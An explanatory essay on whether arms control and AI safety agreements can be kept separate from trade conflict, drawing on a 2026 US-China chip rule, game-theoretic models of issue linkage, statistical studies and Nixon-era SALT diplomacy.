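# Linkage and compartmentalization: can arms control and AI safety agreements be kept apart from trade conflict?

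## What do linkage and compartmentalization mean?

Rival states practise linkage when they tie talks on a shared danger, such as nuclear weapons or advanced AI, to their conflict over trade and technology, and compartmentalization when they keep the two separate. The United States and China did some of each on 19 November 2026. A US rule took effect that day that requires a licence for advanced AI chips bound for data centres, anywhere in the world, that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, as Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). On the same day, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and discussed AI, which US officials now call "super intelligence". According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the two leaders had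 agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that such a system makes. He also said that the United States would restrict sales of advanced chips to China.

Linkage means making progress or concessions on one issue depend on what happens on another. In *The Politics of Linkage*, Stein (1980) describes a state making its course of action on one issue contingent on what another state does in a different area. President Richard Nixon did much to popularize the term, as his administration tied arms talks with the Soviet Union to Soviet conduct elsewhere. Some scholars use it more loosely. The working paper *Issue Linkage and International Cooperation* defines issue linkage as discussing two or more issues together for joint settlement. The two usages mostly coincide, since each concession in a package deal depends on the others. But two leaders can discuss chips and AI safety in the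 same hour without making either depend on the other, which would not be linkage in the stricter sense.

Compartmentalization means negotiating and keeping an agreement on one issue whatever happens on the others. It requires more of the parties than linkage does in at least one respect, because a single government can link two issues by announcing that it will, but both governments have to hold back to keep them apart.

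### Terms from arms control and trade

Arms control covers agreements in which states limit the number, type, testing, placement or use of weapons. It does not require disarmament. A treaty can cap warheads at thousands per side, or require only a warning before a missile launch. Verification is how each party checks that the other is complying, for instance by satellite, data exchange or inspection. Some of these methods require people, money and equipment to cross a border, so trade measures can interfere with them.

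An embargo is a ban on trade with a country, either in everything or in one class of goods, so a country can ban the weapons trade with another and still trade large amounts of food with it. Export controls are rules that forbid the sale of listed goods, software or services to certain countries or buyers, or require a license for it. The two overlap in US export rules, which list a group of countries under an American arms embargo, including China. The chip rule of November 2026 uses that group to define whose access to computing power it restricts.

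Many export controls concern dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses. For example, advanced chips supply compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models, and both hospitals and armies can use the same compute.

Sanctions are penalties, such as frozen bank accounts or a ban on dealings, that a government places on a foreign state, company or person to punish or change their conduct. Export controls are meant to respond to what a buyer could do with a product, and sanctions to what the target has already done, but governments often use one for the purposes of the other. Secondary sanctions penalize foreigners who do business with a sanctioned country. Decoupling, the deliberate cutting of trade, investment and technology ties between two economies, goes further than any one of these measures.

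### Tactical and substantive linkage

Tactical linkage joins unrelated issues to gain bargaining power. Substantive linkage joins issues because a decision on one changes what can be achieved on the other. The distinction is closely associated with the political scientist Ernst Haas, although his *Why Collaborate?* (1980) refers readers to a 1979 essay by Kenneth Oye for a discussion of it.

*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that Trump meant to ask Xi to do more for American farmers. If he had made a promise on AI conditional on Chinese grain purchases, the link would have been tactical, because the amount of grain China buys has no effect on whether an AI system stays under human control. Chips are harder to classify. The supply of advanced chips limits which models a country's companies can train, so a decision on chip sales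 plausibly changes what an AI safety agreement has to cover. A government could also use chip sales as bargaining leverage, in which case the two issues would be linked both tactically and in substance.

Haas argues that linkage arises when governments redefine issues as their knowledge and objectives change, so the subject matter alone does not settle whether issues are linked. Two subjects that look unrelated can become one problem once experts agree on a mechanism that connects them. To detect this in a negotiation, he compares how the parties defined the items before a session with how they group them during it. He then asks whether they are moving the items under a larger heading with more ambitious goals, and whether all of them are coming to accept a common idea behind that heading. Haas admits that the result depends on the analyst's view of the world, which the negotiators may not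 share.

Analysts disagree about which issues are connected in substance. Haas held that the Law of the Sea negotiations had packaged their issues prematurely, as part of a strategy of weaker states, and that the issues had little in common except their location on or under the water. A blog post, *Issue linkage in the Law of the Sea* (2011), calls this "really wrong". The objection has some merit, because the width of a country's coastal waters determines who may fish or drill there and which ships may pass, so a decision on the width changes what the other rules can achieve. For the commodity talks of the 1970s, Haas relied heavily on Robert Rothstein's work, but noted that Rothstein considered the link between issues there essentially tactical, a way to hold together the Group of 77, a varied coalition of developing countries.

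Each government has a reason to describe its own links as substantive and the other side's as tactical, because a substantive link sounds necessary and a tactical one sounds like blackmail.

### Rewards, penalties and unplanned damage

A government can link two issues by promising a reward ("sign this and we will lower the tariff") or threatening a penalty ("test that missile and we will stop the loans"). If a promise works, the government has to deliver the reward, whereas a threat becomes a burden when it fails, because the government must then either carry out the penalty, usually at some harm to its own economy, or back down in public.

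Whether an offer counts as a reward or as the withdrawal of a penalty depends on what the parties regard as normal. Suppose the United States offered to lift a chip restriction in return for inspections of Chinese AI laboratories. American officials would probably call this a reward. Chinese officials might well call it the withdrawal of a penalty that should never have existed, and see no reason to accept inspections in return.

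Linkage is a choice, whereas spillover is the damage that a dispute over something else does to an agreement. Spillover can be deliberate, as when a government suspends inspections in response to a tariff, but it can also happen without anyone planning it. A bank may refuse to pay inspectors' travel costs because it fears sanctions. Legislators who are angry about trade may vote down an unrelated treaty, and officials handling two crises may keep postponing a technical meeting until it no longer takes place.

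Outsiders often cannot tell deliberate pressure from coincidence. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers US export controls, said its November chip rule was meant to stop companies from using remote computing to get round existing restrictions (BIS 2026). Reuters' *US to curb China's access to AI chips as Trump heads to Asia* notes that Trump often makes technology threats before meetings like the one with Xi, which would suggest the rule was meant to put pressure on Xi. It also reports that the Commerce Department was anxious to look strict after accounts that it had ignored chip smuggling, which would suggest a domestic political motive, and both explanations could be true.

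### Five levels of separation

Most agreements are partly separate from the rest of a relationship and partly tied to it. This separation can exist at five levels.

| Level | Separate | Linked |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda | The subject has its own talks and its own timetable | Talks on one subject wait for movement on the other |
| Negotiators | Different officials, with separate instructions, handle each subject | The same people handle both and can trade one against the other |
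| Legal text | Duties and exit clauses concern only the agreement's own subject | Duties depend on trade measures, or a party may withdraw because of them |
| Daily implementation | Inspectors, data, money and equipment keep moving | Sanctions, export controls or visa bans stop something that the agreement needs |
| Choice of retaliation | A government answers a trade measure with a trade measure | It answers by suspending the agreement |

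Even when negotiators handle issues separately, their heads of government rarely do. Trump met Xi in Shenzhen with Bessent and Marco Rubio, the Secretary of State, whose agencies had helped to draft the chip curbs, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Heads of government can trade a concession on any issue for a concession on any other. A state can realistically separate only the work of the officials below them, who know the technical detail and meet more often.

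The legal text is the easiest level to inspect, since anyone with a copy can look for a condition about trade, but by itself it gives the least protection. Even if a treaty has no such condition, a finance ministry can still freeze the account that pays for inspections, and the people who write sanctions may never have read the treaty.

Retaliation is the hardest level to observe in advance, because before a quarrel it exists only in what each side expects of the other. Lohmann (1997), in *Linkage Politics*, studies it with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In a single round, each of two players does better by cheating, whatever the other does, yet both are worse off if both cheat than if neither does. When the game is repeated, the fear of punishment in later rounds can keep them cooperating. Lohmann allows punishment to cross between games, so a player who cheats on one issue also loses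 cooperation on another. The added threat can strengthen cooperation in both games, but a breakdown in one can then cause a breakdown in the other. Two states could be in this position even if their talks, delegations and texts were all separate.

A hypothetical case shows how the levels can diverge. Two rivals, Arden and Belmar, agree to warn each other before every missile test, and each may place sensors near the other's test sites. They negotiate in a forum that deals only with this agreement, and its text does not mention trade. However, Arden's deputy foreign minister leads both the missile talks and the tariff talks. A year later, during a dispute over machine tools, Arden puts export controls on electronics bound for Belmar. Belmar responds with a tariff on Arden's cars but keeps sending its test warnings.

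The new controls also cover spare parts for Arden's own sensors in Belmar, and the licence takes eight months. During that time, Arden cannot check whether Belmar's warnings are complete. The agreement is separate from the trade conflict in its agenda, its text and the choice of retaliation, but linked to it through its negotiators and daily implementation. Nobody in Arden meant to weaken its verification. Officials could have avoided the gap with a carve-out, a written exception that lets specified activity continue despite sanctions or export controls.

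### How to tell whether separation worked

Separation has worked if the parties reached an agreement, or kept carrying it out, while the economic conflict between them grew worse. Both conditions need dated evidence. Evidence of worsening conflict means new tariffs, controls or sanctions within the period in question; an agreement that lasts through ten years without them does not show that separation worked. Evidence that the parties carried out the agreement means the acts its text requires, such as inspections and data exchanges, because a treaty can remain legally in force long after the parties have stopped complying with it.

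A promise to reach an agreement does not pass either. On 20 November Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what the guardrails would contain, when the two governments would negotiate them or how they would apply.

Survival alone does not prove that separation caused it. There are at least four other explanations:

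- The agreement may be self-enforcing, meaning that each party gains more by keeping it than by breaking it, without rewards or threats from outside. Such an agreement would probably last whether or not anyone tried to protect it.
- The economic dispute may never have touched anything that the agreement needed.
- One government may have quietly paid for the agreement's survival with a concession on trade. In that case linkage saved it, and an observer who saw only the public record would draw the opposite lesson.
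- Something else may have held up the whole relationship. The Straits Times judged that Trump and Xi leaned heavily on personal rapport to keep relations steady, and rapport of that kind could sustain AI talks and a trade truce alike.

Governments are likely to separate the subjects on which they already expect an agreement to last, so some of the durability of separated agreements is probably due to this selection and not to separation itself.

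A deliberate decision to keep an agreement separate from a trade dispute is stronger evidence of compartmentalization than the agreement's survival. Records might show that officials considered suspending the agreement in response to a trade measure but chose another response, or that they wrote a carve-out before the damage occurred. It also helps to compare two agreements between the same states during the same dispute, if only the one they had chosen to keep separate from it kept working. An agreement's collapse does not by itself show linkage, since it can collapse because one party cheated on its terms, for reasons unrelated to trade.

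The case for linkage has similar problems. Its advocates claim that linking issues makes states more likely to reach an agreement and to stay committed to it. Before *Issue Linkage and International Cooperation* tested both claims, the support for them consisted of suggestive case studies and a few indirect statistical tests.

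## When does tying two issues together help an agreement, and when does it endanger it?

In theory, linkage makes agreements easier to reach through side payments, in which a state accepts a loss on one issue in return for a gain on another. It should also make them easier to keep through shared enforcement, in which a state that cheats on one issue loses cooperation on both. Both mechanisms work well as long as the trade relationship is stable and each state can see what the other is doing, but rivals can rarely count on those conditions.

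### Linkage as a side payment

A state will not willingly sign an agreement that leaves it worse off, even if the other side would gain far more than it loses. A benefit on another issue can make up for the loss. Take Arden and Belmar again, and suppose that Arden would gain 5 from a limit on missiles and Belmar would lose 2, so Belmar refuses. Belmar would gain 4 from a tariff cut and Arden would lose 1, so Arden refuses that. If they sign both, Arden gains 4 overall and Belmar gains 2.

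In *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, Tollison and Willett (1979) took this argument from the economics of exchange. They thought most well-known linkage proposals came from countries trying to extend their bargaining power from an area they dominated into others, and they offered mutual benefit as an additional reason to link. On this view, even tactical linkage can benefit both sides if each state receives something it values more than the other does.

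Adding an issue can also ruin a deal. *Negotiation arithmetic* (Sebenius 1983) studies how adding or subtracting issues changes the zone of possible agreement, which is the set of deals that every party prefers to no deal. Some additions create or widen the zone, but others only help the stronger side take more, or shrink the zone to nothing. Suppose Arden insists that its package with Belmar also settle a dispute over an island, on terms that gain Arden 3 and lose Belmar 6. Belmar would then be 4 worse off than with no deal, and the two can agree only if they drop the island. Sebenius adds that unintended complexity and transaction costs, the time and effort that bargaining takes, can upset the calculation. *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations* (Carraro and Marchiori 2004) finds the same concern about transaction costs in both of these early works.

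Side payments also run into practical trouble. In *Issue Linkage and International Cooperation*, the political scientist Paul Poast describes how American diplomats under President Barack Obama tried to find countries that would take prisoners from Guantánamo Bay. They told Slovenia to accept one if it wanted a meeting with Obama, but the exchange never happened. When they asked the president of Yemen to start a rehabilitation programme, he asked how many dollars the United States would bring. However, he could not promise to hold the men for more than a few weeks, so no payment would have secured what the Americans wanted. Poast also cites the political scientist James Morrow's warning that the other side may read an offer of linkage as a sign of weakness.

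Discussing two issues together can help even if the states do nothing but talk. *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy* (Trager 2024) uses a bargaining model to study when costless diplomacy, meaning statements a state could make whether or not they were true, conveys information. With one issue it conveys none, presumably because every state has a reason to say that it cares a great deal. With two or more, states can sometimes communicate which one matters more to them. This requires only that they discuss the issues together, so two governments could get this benefit and still keep their agreements separate.

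### Linkage as shared enforcement

A side payment may persuade a state to sign, but it does not stop the state from taking the payment and then cheating. The theory uses the repeated prisoner's dilemma to analyze what deters cheating, focusing on how much a cheater stands to lose.

Suppose each state receives a benefit c in every period in which both keep an agreement. A state that cheats receives c + g in that period, where g is its one-time gain. The other state then ends cooperation for good, and the cheater receives only c − ℓ in each later period, where ℓ is the loss from not having the agreement. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight that the state puts on the next period compared with this one. Seen from today, the loss in the next period counts as δℓ, the loss in the period after that as δ²ℓ, and so on. These add up to:

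δℓ + δ²ℓ + δ³ℓ + … = [δ/(1−δ)]·ℓ

The state keeps the agreement if the gain from cheating is no larger than this sum:

g ≤ [δ/(1−δ)]·ℓ

With δ = 0.5, the fraction in brackets equals 1 and the test becomes simply whether g is at most ℓ. Consider an arms agreement that is tempting to break and a trade agreement that is not:

| Agreement | Gain from cheating (g) | Loss in each later period (ℓ) | Does it hold at δ = 0.5? |
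|---|---|---|---|
| Arms alone | 6 | 4 | No |
| Trade alone | 1 | 5 | Yes |
| Arms and trade joined | 7 | 9 | Yes |

The joined row adds together the gains from cheating as well as the losses, because a state that will lose both agreements for cheating on one may as well cheat on both. Even so, the arms agreement now holds, because trade's 4 spare units of deterrence more than cover the 2 that arms lacked. The arms agreement alone needs a δ of at least 0.6, but the joined pair needs only about 0.44, so linkage lets less patient governments cooperate.

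McGinnis (1986), in *Issue Linkage and the Evolution of International Cooperation*, proved that when two players face several prisoner's dilemmas at once, strategies that connect the games can sustain cooperation in a game where it would be irrational if that game were played alone. Economists developed the same idea to explain price-fixing. Bernheim and Whinston (1990), in *Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior*, identified conditions under which firms can collude more easily because they compete with each other in several markets.

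Thomas (1998), in *Multimarket Contact and Imperfect Information*, works through an example of their argument. Two firms sell the same product at the same cost, and either could undercut the other and take all the customers. They can keep prices high only if δ, the weight they put on the next period, is at least 0.5. In a second market that weight is δ², as it would be if the firms set prices there half as often, so δ must be at least 0.707. If the firms link the two markets, the condition becomes δ + δ² ≥ 1, which requires a δ of only 0.618. Firms with a δ of 0.65 could keep prices high in both markets by linking them, but in only the first if they kept them separate.

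The gain from linking two markets comes entirely from the differences between them. If the markets are identical and every firm can see everything the others do, linking them doubles both the temptation to cheat and the punishment for cheating, so cooperation is no easier to sustain. Bernheim and Whinston call this an "irrelevance result". Likewise, tying together two equally fragile agreements between states does not make either stronger.

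In *Linkage Politics*, Lohmann extends the argument to domestic politics. A government deals with both other governments and groups at home, and it may have a stronger incentive to keep its word to one than to the other. If breaking a promise abroad also ends cooperation at home, a domestic incentive that is more than strong enough can make up for a foreign one that is too weak.

The table adds up the losses, which assumes that losing one agreement does not change the value of the other. *Issue Linkage, Delegation, and International Policy Cooperation* drops this assumption. Its results depend on whether the issues are substitutes, where having one makes the other less necessary, or complements, where each is more valuable with the other. Suppose two states have a hotline and an exchange of satellite data, and either is enough to prevent most false alarms. Losing one would do little harm,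 but losing both would do a lot, so the threat to end both deters more than the two separate threats combined. Now suppose they have a limit on missiles and an inspection scheme that makes the limit credible. Losing either one already destroys most of the benefit, so threatening to end both adds little deterrence, while the gain from cheating on both may still be larger than the gain from cheating on one. For complements, the paper suggests that it can be better to delegate the issues to different, independent national agencies.

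### How a link causes damage

If payoffs never change and both sides have perfect information, the option to link cannot hurt. Two agreements that each pass the test alone also pass it together, because adding two true inequalities gives another true one. If the pair would fail but one agreement would hold by itself, the parties can leave them separate. Linking can do harm only through factors this model leaves out: shocks to the payoffs, false alarms, domestic vetoes, and links too rigid to undo when one of these occurs.

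Arden and Belmar have an arms agreement with g = 3 and ℓ = 4, which holds on its own at δ = 0.5, and they have tied it to a healthy trade agreement. A shock then makes protecting domestic industry more attractive and the remaining trade less valuable, so for trade g rises to 5 and ℓ falls to 1. If the agreements were separate, the trade agreement would end and the arms agreement would continue. With an all-or-nothing link, the total gain from cheating is 8 and the total loss is 5, so both end. Decoupling would probably lower ℓ in this way, since a country that has already cut most of its trade with a rival has little trade left to lose.

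Linking an arms agreement to trade can also protect it against shocks that arise in arms. If a new weapon raised the gain from cheating on arms from 3 to 5, the agreement would fail alone. Joined to trade at its original values (g = 1, ℓ = 5), it would survive, because the combined gain from cheating would be 6 and the combined loss 9. A link therefore exchanges the risk of a shock in arms for the risk of a shock in trade, and whether that is wise depends on which relationship is more likely to go wrong.

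Between rivals, a trade agreement is usually more likely to break down than a security agreement. Suppose a security agreement has a 5% chance of breaking down in any year, a trade agreement has a 30% chance, and the two risks are independent. On its own, the security agreement lasts 20 years on average (1/0.05). If either breakdown ends both agreements, the chance that both survive a given year is 0.95 × 0.70 = 0.665. The yearly risk is then 33.5%, and the security agreement lasts about three years on average. Even if the link removed the security agreement's own 5% risk, the agreement would last only 3.3 years. With these numbers, a full link makes sense only if it also makes trade breakdowns much rarer, or if there would be no security agreement without it. A weaker link does much less harm. If one trade breakdown in ten spread to the security agreement, the agreement would last almost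 13 years.

#### False alarms

The enforcement formula also assumes that a state can recognize cheating. Thomas considers firms that cannot observe each other's prices. A firm that suddenly sells very little does not know whether customers disappeared or its rival secretly undercut it, but if it never punishes, its rival will undercut it. Thomas supposes that each of two markets has a one in four chance of a bad shock, and that firms respond to a shock by ending cooperation for good.

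| | Cooperation survives in both markets | In one | In neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate markets | 9/16 | 6/16 | 1/16 |
| Linked markets | 9/16 | 0 | 7/16 |

The link raises the chance of losing everything from about 6% to 44%, because it turns every partial failure into a total one. This happens even though the link makes shocks no more likely and nobody cheats in any of these cases.

Thomas admits that these strategies are too simple, and the rest of his paper lets firms choose the best punishments available. They can then gain from linking markets by reacting more mildly when one looks bad and more harshly when both do. Linking may not help if one market is perfectly transparent. That market never looks bad by accident, so the harsher reaction is never used and does not deter cheating in the other market. If the other market is very noisy, firms can do better by keeping the two apart,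 because its frequent shocks would destabilize the transparent one. But Thomas also finds that linking two noisy markets can raise profits.

Arms and trade often resemble his case of one clear market and one noisy one. Governments can count missile silos fairly well by satellite, but they can argue for years about whether a subsidy breaks a trade agreement. If they link the two issues, an honest disagreement about a subsidy can end missile limits that both sides have obeyed.

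#### Vetoes at home

Governments also have to get their agreements past legislatures, ministries and lobbies. If a legislature has an 80% chance of approving an arms treaty and a 60% chance of approving a trade agreement, and the two votes are independent, requiring both to pass cuts the chance of getting either agreement to 48%. Lohmann's model shows a similar risk during the life of an agreement, because a defection in domestic politics can set off a breakdown abroad. She works out conditions under which governments are better off delinking the two. Poast lists more ordinary drawbacks, such as the unpopularity of a trade concession with voters and the work of making sure that the state complies with it.

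But linkage can also weaken a veto. If farmers block a trade agreement that would help manufacturers, tying farm policy to industrial exports gives the manufacturers a reason to fight the farmers. The example excludes this effect because it assumes that the votes are independent. A government that expects opposition therefore needs to know whether the extra issue would bring it more supporters or more opponents.

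#### Links that nobody can undo

Governments could avoid most of this damage if they could drop a link as soon as it became harmful. But a link deters cheating only if the other side believes it will be enforced, and the other side won't believe this if the government unlinks whenever punishment becomes inconvenient. A government that can never unlink, though, has to let a trade shock end its arms agreement. Ideally the link would apply to deliberate cheating and not to bad luck, but governments would again have the problem of telling them apart.

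A one-way link, under which a breach of the arms agreement ends both agreements but a breach of the trade agreement ends only trade, avoids part of the dilemma. In the first example (arms at g = 6 and ℓ = 4, trade at g = 1 and ℓ = 5), the arms agreement still holds, because a state that cheats on arms gains 6 but loses 9. In the later example, the arms agreement survives when trade breaks down, because its own terms (3 against 4) are enough. If trade broke down in the first example, however, the arms agreement would lose the support it needed and fail, even though no rule required it to. Separation or a one-way link can therefore protect an agreement from the loss of the other only if it is self-enforcing on its own terms.

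### What the statistical studies found

It is difficult to test whether linkage helps states reach agreement because treaty databases leave out failed negotiations. In *Does Issue Linkage Work?*, Poast (2012) treated this as the main gap to fill. He searched published diplomatic histories for failed talks on military alliances in Europe and combined them with an existing database of alliance treaties. He counted a trade offer as linkage because states can and often do negotiate alliances and trade separately.

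His full dataset, described in *Issue Linkage and International Cooperation*, covers 308 negotiations from 1815 to 1945. Of these, 181 ended in agreement and 127 did not. The records show an economic offer in only 20 of them, 12 involving trade and 8 involving aid. In one of the failures, in 1816, Spain wanted British help against rebellions in its colonies but refused Britain's demand to open those colonies to trade.

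Poast used a method called matching, pairing each negotiation from 1860 to 1945 that included an offer of trade with a similar one that did not. He found that an offer raised the probability of agreement by 36 percentage points. Historians may have failed to record some offers in talks that collapsed, which would make linkage look more successful than it was. After allowing for this under modest assumptions, he put the largest possible effect at 23 points.

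Poast found the opposite for 1815 to 1859, when a trade offer lowered the probability of agreement by 51 percentage points, though he warns that the sample is small. He had expected trade offers to have less effect in these years, because European governments came to accept free trade agreements only after Britain and France signed one in 1860. Before then, many suspected that British talk of free trade served British power.

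The exact figures are uncertain because they rest on only a dozen trade offers in 130 years and differ greatly between the periods. Matching corrects only for differences the researcher has measured, such as the size of armies and whether the states shared borders. Governments may have offered trade mainly where they already expected to succeed. Poast acknowledges a version of this objection by the political scientist George Downs and his colleagues, who would argue that states add issues to a treaty when they were likely to agree on the main one anyway. Poast takes the rarity of the offers to mean that linkage is costly.

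*Can Issue Linkage Improve Treaty Credibility?* (Poast 2013) examines whether states keep linked agreements by studying buffer states, which lie between two countries that are at war or recently were. Poast chose them as a hard test because their neighbours are prone to invade them and allies are reluctant to stand by them. Buffer states whose alliances contained trade provisions suffered fewer opportunistic violations by their allies and fewer attacks by third parties than those in other alliance arrangements, and they avoided invasion and occupation more often. This fits the theory that trade gives an ally more to lose, but it also fits the simpler explanation that countries agree to trade provisions with the buffer states they already care most about.

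In *International Institutions and Issue Linkage*, Davis (2004) analysed US negotiations with Japan and the European Union about agriculture from 1970 to 1999. Governments rarely open this sector willingly, but both Japan and Europe were more likely to liberalize it when the negotiation had an institutionalized link between farm and industrial issues. In her case studies, she traces the effect to domestic lobbying, since the link brought in groups that would otherwise have stayed out of a fight about agriculture. Her earlier working paper, *Linkage and Legalism in Institutions* (2001), found that this kind of link was the most important source of leverage for major reform, ahead of legal pressure from trade rules. Poast objects that she inferred linkage from the setting of the talks instead of observing the offers themselves.

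### Do these results apply to rivals?

Linkage may work less well between rivals than between allies, even when the stakes are equally high. Poast argues that if it works for alliances, where a state's survival may be at stake, it should work almost anywhere. But allies generally want each other to be strong, so a trade concession that enriches the other side also helps the alliance. Between rivals, the same concession may pay for the weapons that the agreement is supposed to limit. The buffer-state result also concerns a promise to defend another state, whereas arms control requires each state to limit its own forces without being sure that its enemy will do the same.

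Poast's later book, *Arguing About Alliances*, suggests another difference between allies and rivals. According to a roundtable published by the International Security Studies Forum, the book argues that the success of alliance talks depends on whether the parties have compatible war plans and whether they have attractive alternatives to an agreement. When countries already agree on whom to fight, a trade offer may only need to settle small remaining disagreements. Rivals plan to fight each other, so their disagreements are likely to be larger.

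Davis studied U.S. allies bargaining over two economic issues under trade rules they all accepted. The lobbying she describes could still work between rivals, since exporters everywhere dislike losing customers. It would be weaker where a government regards those exporters as a security problem, and where no institution makes the link between issues credible.

The enforcement theory transfers more easily because it does not depend on the parties liking each other. The firms in Bernheim and Whinston's model are competitors, and Trager's result about information concerns states trying to learn what the other will fight for. But linkage works in this theory only if the linked issue is valuable and stable, and trade between rivals may be neither. The negative estimate for 1815 to 1859 is weak, but it is consistent with the idea that offering trade has little effect on governments that do not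 want it.

Poast and Davis also measured the benefits of linkage more directly than its dangers. They asked whether states signed more agreements, kept their promises or opened their markets when issues were linked. They did not estimate how often trade disputes ended security agreements that adversaries would otherwise have kept.

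## Did tying arms control to Soviet conduct work, 1968–1980?

Between 1968 and 1980, three American presidents tied nuclear arms talks with the Soviet Union to Soviet conduct elsewhere and got little in return. Linkage delayed the talks and later kept a signed treaty from entering into force, but it did not get Soviet troops out of Czechoslovakia or Afghanistan. It worked best over Berlin and within arms control, where the linked issues were connected in substance.

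### Johnson and Czechoslovakia

The Soviet Union used linkage first. President Lyndon Johnson spent his last two years in office pressing for talks on strategic weapons, meaning long-range nuclear forces and the defences against them. Soviet leaders delayed by tying the talks to settlements in Vietnam and the Middle East, according to the State Department Office of the Historian's *Summary* of its records on Johnson's Soviet policy. Premier Alexei Kosygin agreed to talks in June 1968, although neither conflict had been settled. On 19 August Soviet leaders invited Johnson to Leningrad, and the next day Kosygin proposed opening the arms talks in Geneva on 30 September. The White House planned to announce the summit on 21 August.

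On 20 August, Soviet and allied troops invaded Czechoslovakia to stop its communist government's reforms. Soviet ambassador Anatoly Dobrynin went to the White House that evening to inform Johnson. At the same time, Secretary of State Dean Rusk was telling a Democratic Party committee that he expected early arms talks, according to a news summary in the CIA's files, *From Washington Post, Friday, 23 Aug 1968* (1968). Johnson postponed the announcement.

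He had foreseen the danger. CAFE's *A Shattering Moment* quotes his memoirs, in which he wrote that drastic action in Czechoslovakia would derail the talks "at least for a time". But the prospect of talks may have restrained Johnson more than it restrained the Soviets. A 2008 article in The Foreign Service Journal describes his hope for a Leningrad summit as a compelling reason for Washington's muted response before the invasion. Rusk raised the crisis with Dobrynin only once, to say that American public opinion was beginning to view it with alarm, not to threaten to cancel the talks.

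Johnson did not stick to the penalty either. From September he tried to revive the summit, although his national security adviser thought the Kremlin should first set a date for withdrawing its troops. Washington proposed meeting in Geneva in mid-December but got no firm answer, and President-elect Richard Nixon told Moscow he objected. Soviet troops were still in Czechoslovakia when the talks finally opened in Helsinki on 17 November 1969, the date given in Garrity and Mahan's *Nixon and Arms Control*.

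### Condition or influence?

Nixon made linkage a general policy. On 4 February 1969 he wrote to his secretaries of state and defence that the great issues were "fundamentally interrelated" (Office of the Historian, *Foreign Relations, 1969-1976, Volume I, Foundations of Foreign Policy*). He added that Johnson's administration had tried to insulate agreements from conflicts elsewhere. He thought this might be sound for cultural or scientific exchanges, but not for the most important questions.

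Nixon said he did not mean to create "artificial linkages" between specific elements of different issues. But he wanted the timing of the strategic arms talks to depend partly on progress in the Middle East and in the Paris talks on Vietnam, and he wanted to leave open publicly the possibility that there would be no arms talks.

Nixon was milder with Dobrynin on 17 February. According to the American record in the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, he said that agreement on one issue did not have to depend on settling others, but that progress in one area was bound to influence the rest. For example, he said, trouble in Berlin would make it harder to win Senate approval for the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which aims to stop more countries from acquiring nuclear weapons.

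Making one agreement conditional on another would have been linkage, and a president can waive a condition he has set. The damage Nixon predicted from Berlin would be spillover, because a crisis there would anger senators whatever the president wanted.

Because Nixon controlled the timing of the arms talks, any prediction he made that a crisis would delay them was hard to distinguish from a condition. It was also a threat that he could later deny. Malcolm Toon, the American diplomat who drafted the record, thought the Soviets were uneasy about what linkage meant. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, saw an opportunity in their readiness to discuss many subjects. "In other words, we have the 'linkage'," he wrote to Nixon, adding that the problem was how to play it. The vagueness of linkage left Nixon free to punish or overlook Soviet conduct as he chose, but it also made it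 hard for Soviet leaders to know what penalty a particular act would bring.

### What Nixon sought and what he got

Nixon most wanted help ending the Vietnam war. He told French President Charles de Gaulle that 85 percent of North Vietnam's weapons came from the Soviet Union, which suggested that Moscow could put pressure on its ally. Kissinger concedes in *Foreword to Soviet-American Relations* that this hope was premature. He writes that in 1969 Soviet leaders saw the war as a chance for "reverse-linkage", a way to put pressure on the United States.

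Kissinger himself set the condition aside in Moscow in April 1972. Nixon sent him several messages telling him not to discuss other subjects if the Vietnam talks were unsatisfactory. The talks were unsatisfactory, and Kissinger discussed arms control anyway. Nixon was angry but accepted the results, according to *Historical Research Project No. 1454 United States-Soviet Summits 1972-1979* (1985), a once-secret study by State Department historians, held in the CIA's files.

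Nixon did no better in the Middle East. In 1970 the Soviet Union sent troops and combat aircraft to defend Egyptian positions along the Suez Canal, and talks on the region before the 1972 summit were inconclusive. Kissinger writes that Nixon was not eager to force a decision on the issue in his first term, because he doubted he could conduct so many negotiations at once.

Linkage worked better over Berlin. The Western powers wanted guaranteed access to West Berlin, an enclave inside East Germany. In January 1971, with Nixon's approval, Kissinger tied the Berlin negotiations to progress in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), and SALT to a freeze on the Soviet missile build-up. Moscow tried the reverse and withheld its agreement to a summit to get progress on Berlin. Kissinger calls this a major miscalculation. The West German parliament would not ratify treaties that Moscow wanted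 without an agreement on access to Berlin, and that agreement needed American consent.

The four powers that controlled Berlin reached an agreement in September 1971 that lasted until the Wall fell. The connection between Berlin and the German treaties was more credible than Nixon and Kissinger's demands over Vietnam because they had not invented it. But Garrity and Mahan found that Kissinger was prepared to stall the Berlin talks even if this brought down Willy Brandt, the chancellor of West Germany, a US ally.

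Nixon also succeeded in linking two issues within arms control. Moscow wanted to limit anti-ballistic missile (ABM) defences first and leave offensive missiles for later. Nixon insisted on dealing with both together, and on 20 May 1971 the two governments announced that they would. This was substantive linkage, because a country facing strong missile defences has a reason to build more missiles to overcome them.

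### The Moscow summit of May 1972

Nixon was due in Moscow for a summit on 22 May 1972. At the end of March, North Vietnam launched a large offensive with Soviet-supplied weapons. Kissinger expected Moscow to cancel the summit if the United States bombed more heavily, and he proposed cancelling first to avoid the humiliation. Treasury Secretary John Connally talked him and Nixon out of it, arguing that whoever cancelled would take the blame. On 8 May Nixon announced that he was resuming the bombing around Hanoi and Haiphong and mining Haiphong's harbour. Three days later the Soviet trade minister indicated to Nixon that the summit was still on.

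In Moscow, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev told Nixon that it had not been easy to go ahead with the summit after the American action in Vietnam. They then signed the ABM Treaty, which limited missile defences, and an Interim Agreement that froze parts of their offensive forces for five years. The two agreements are known as SALT I.

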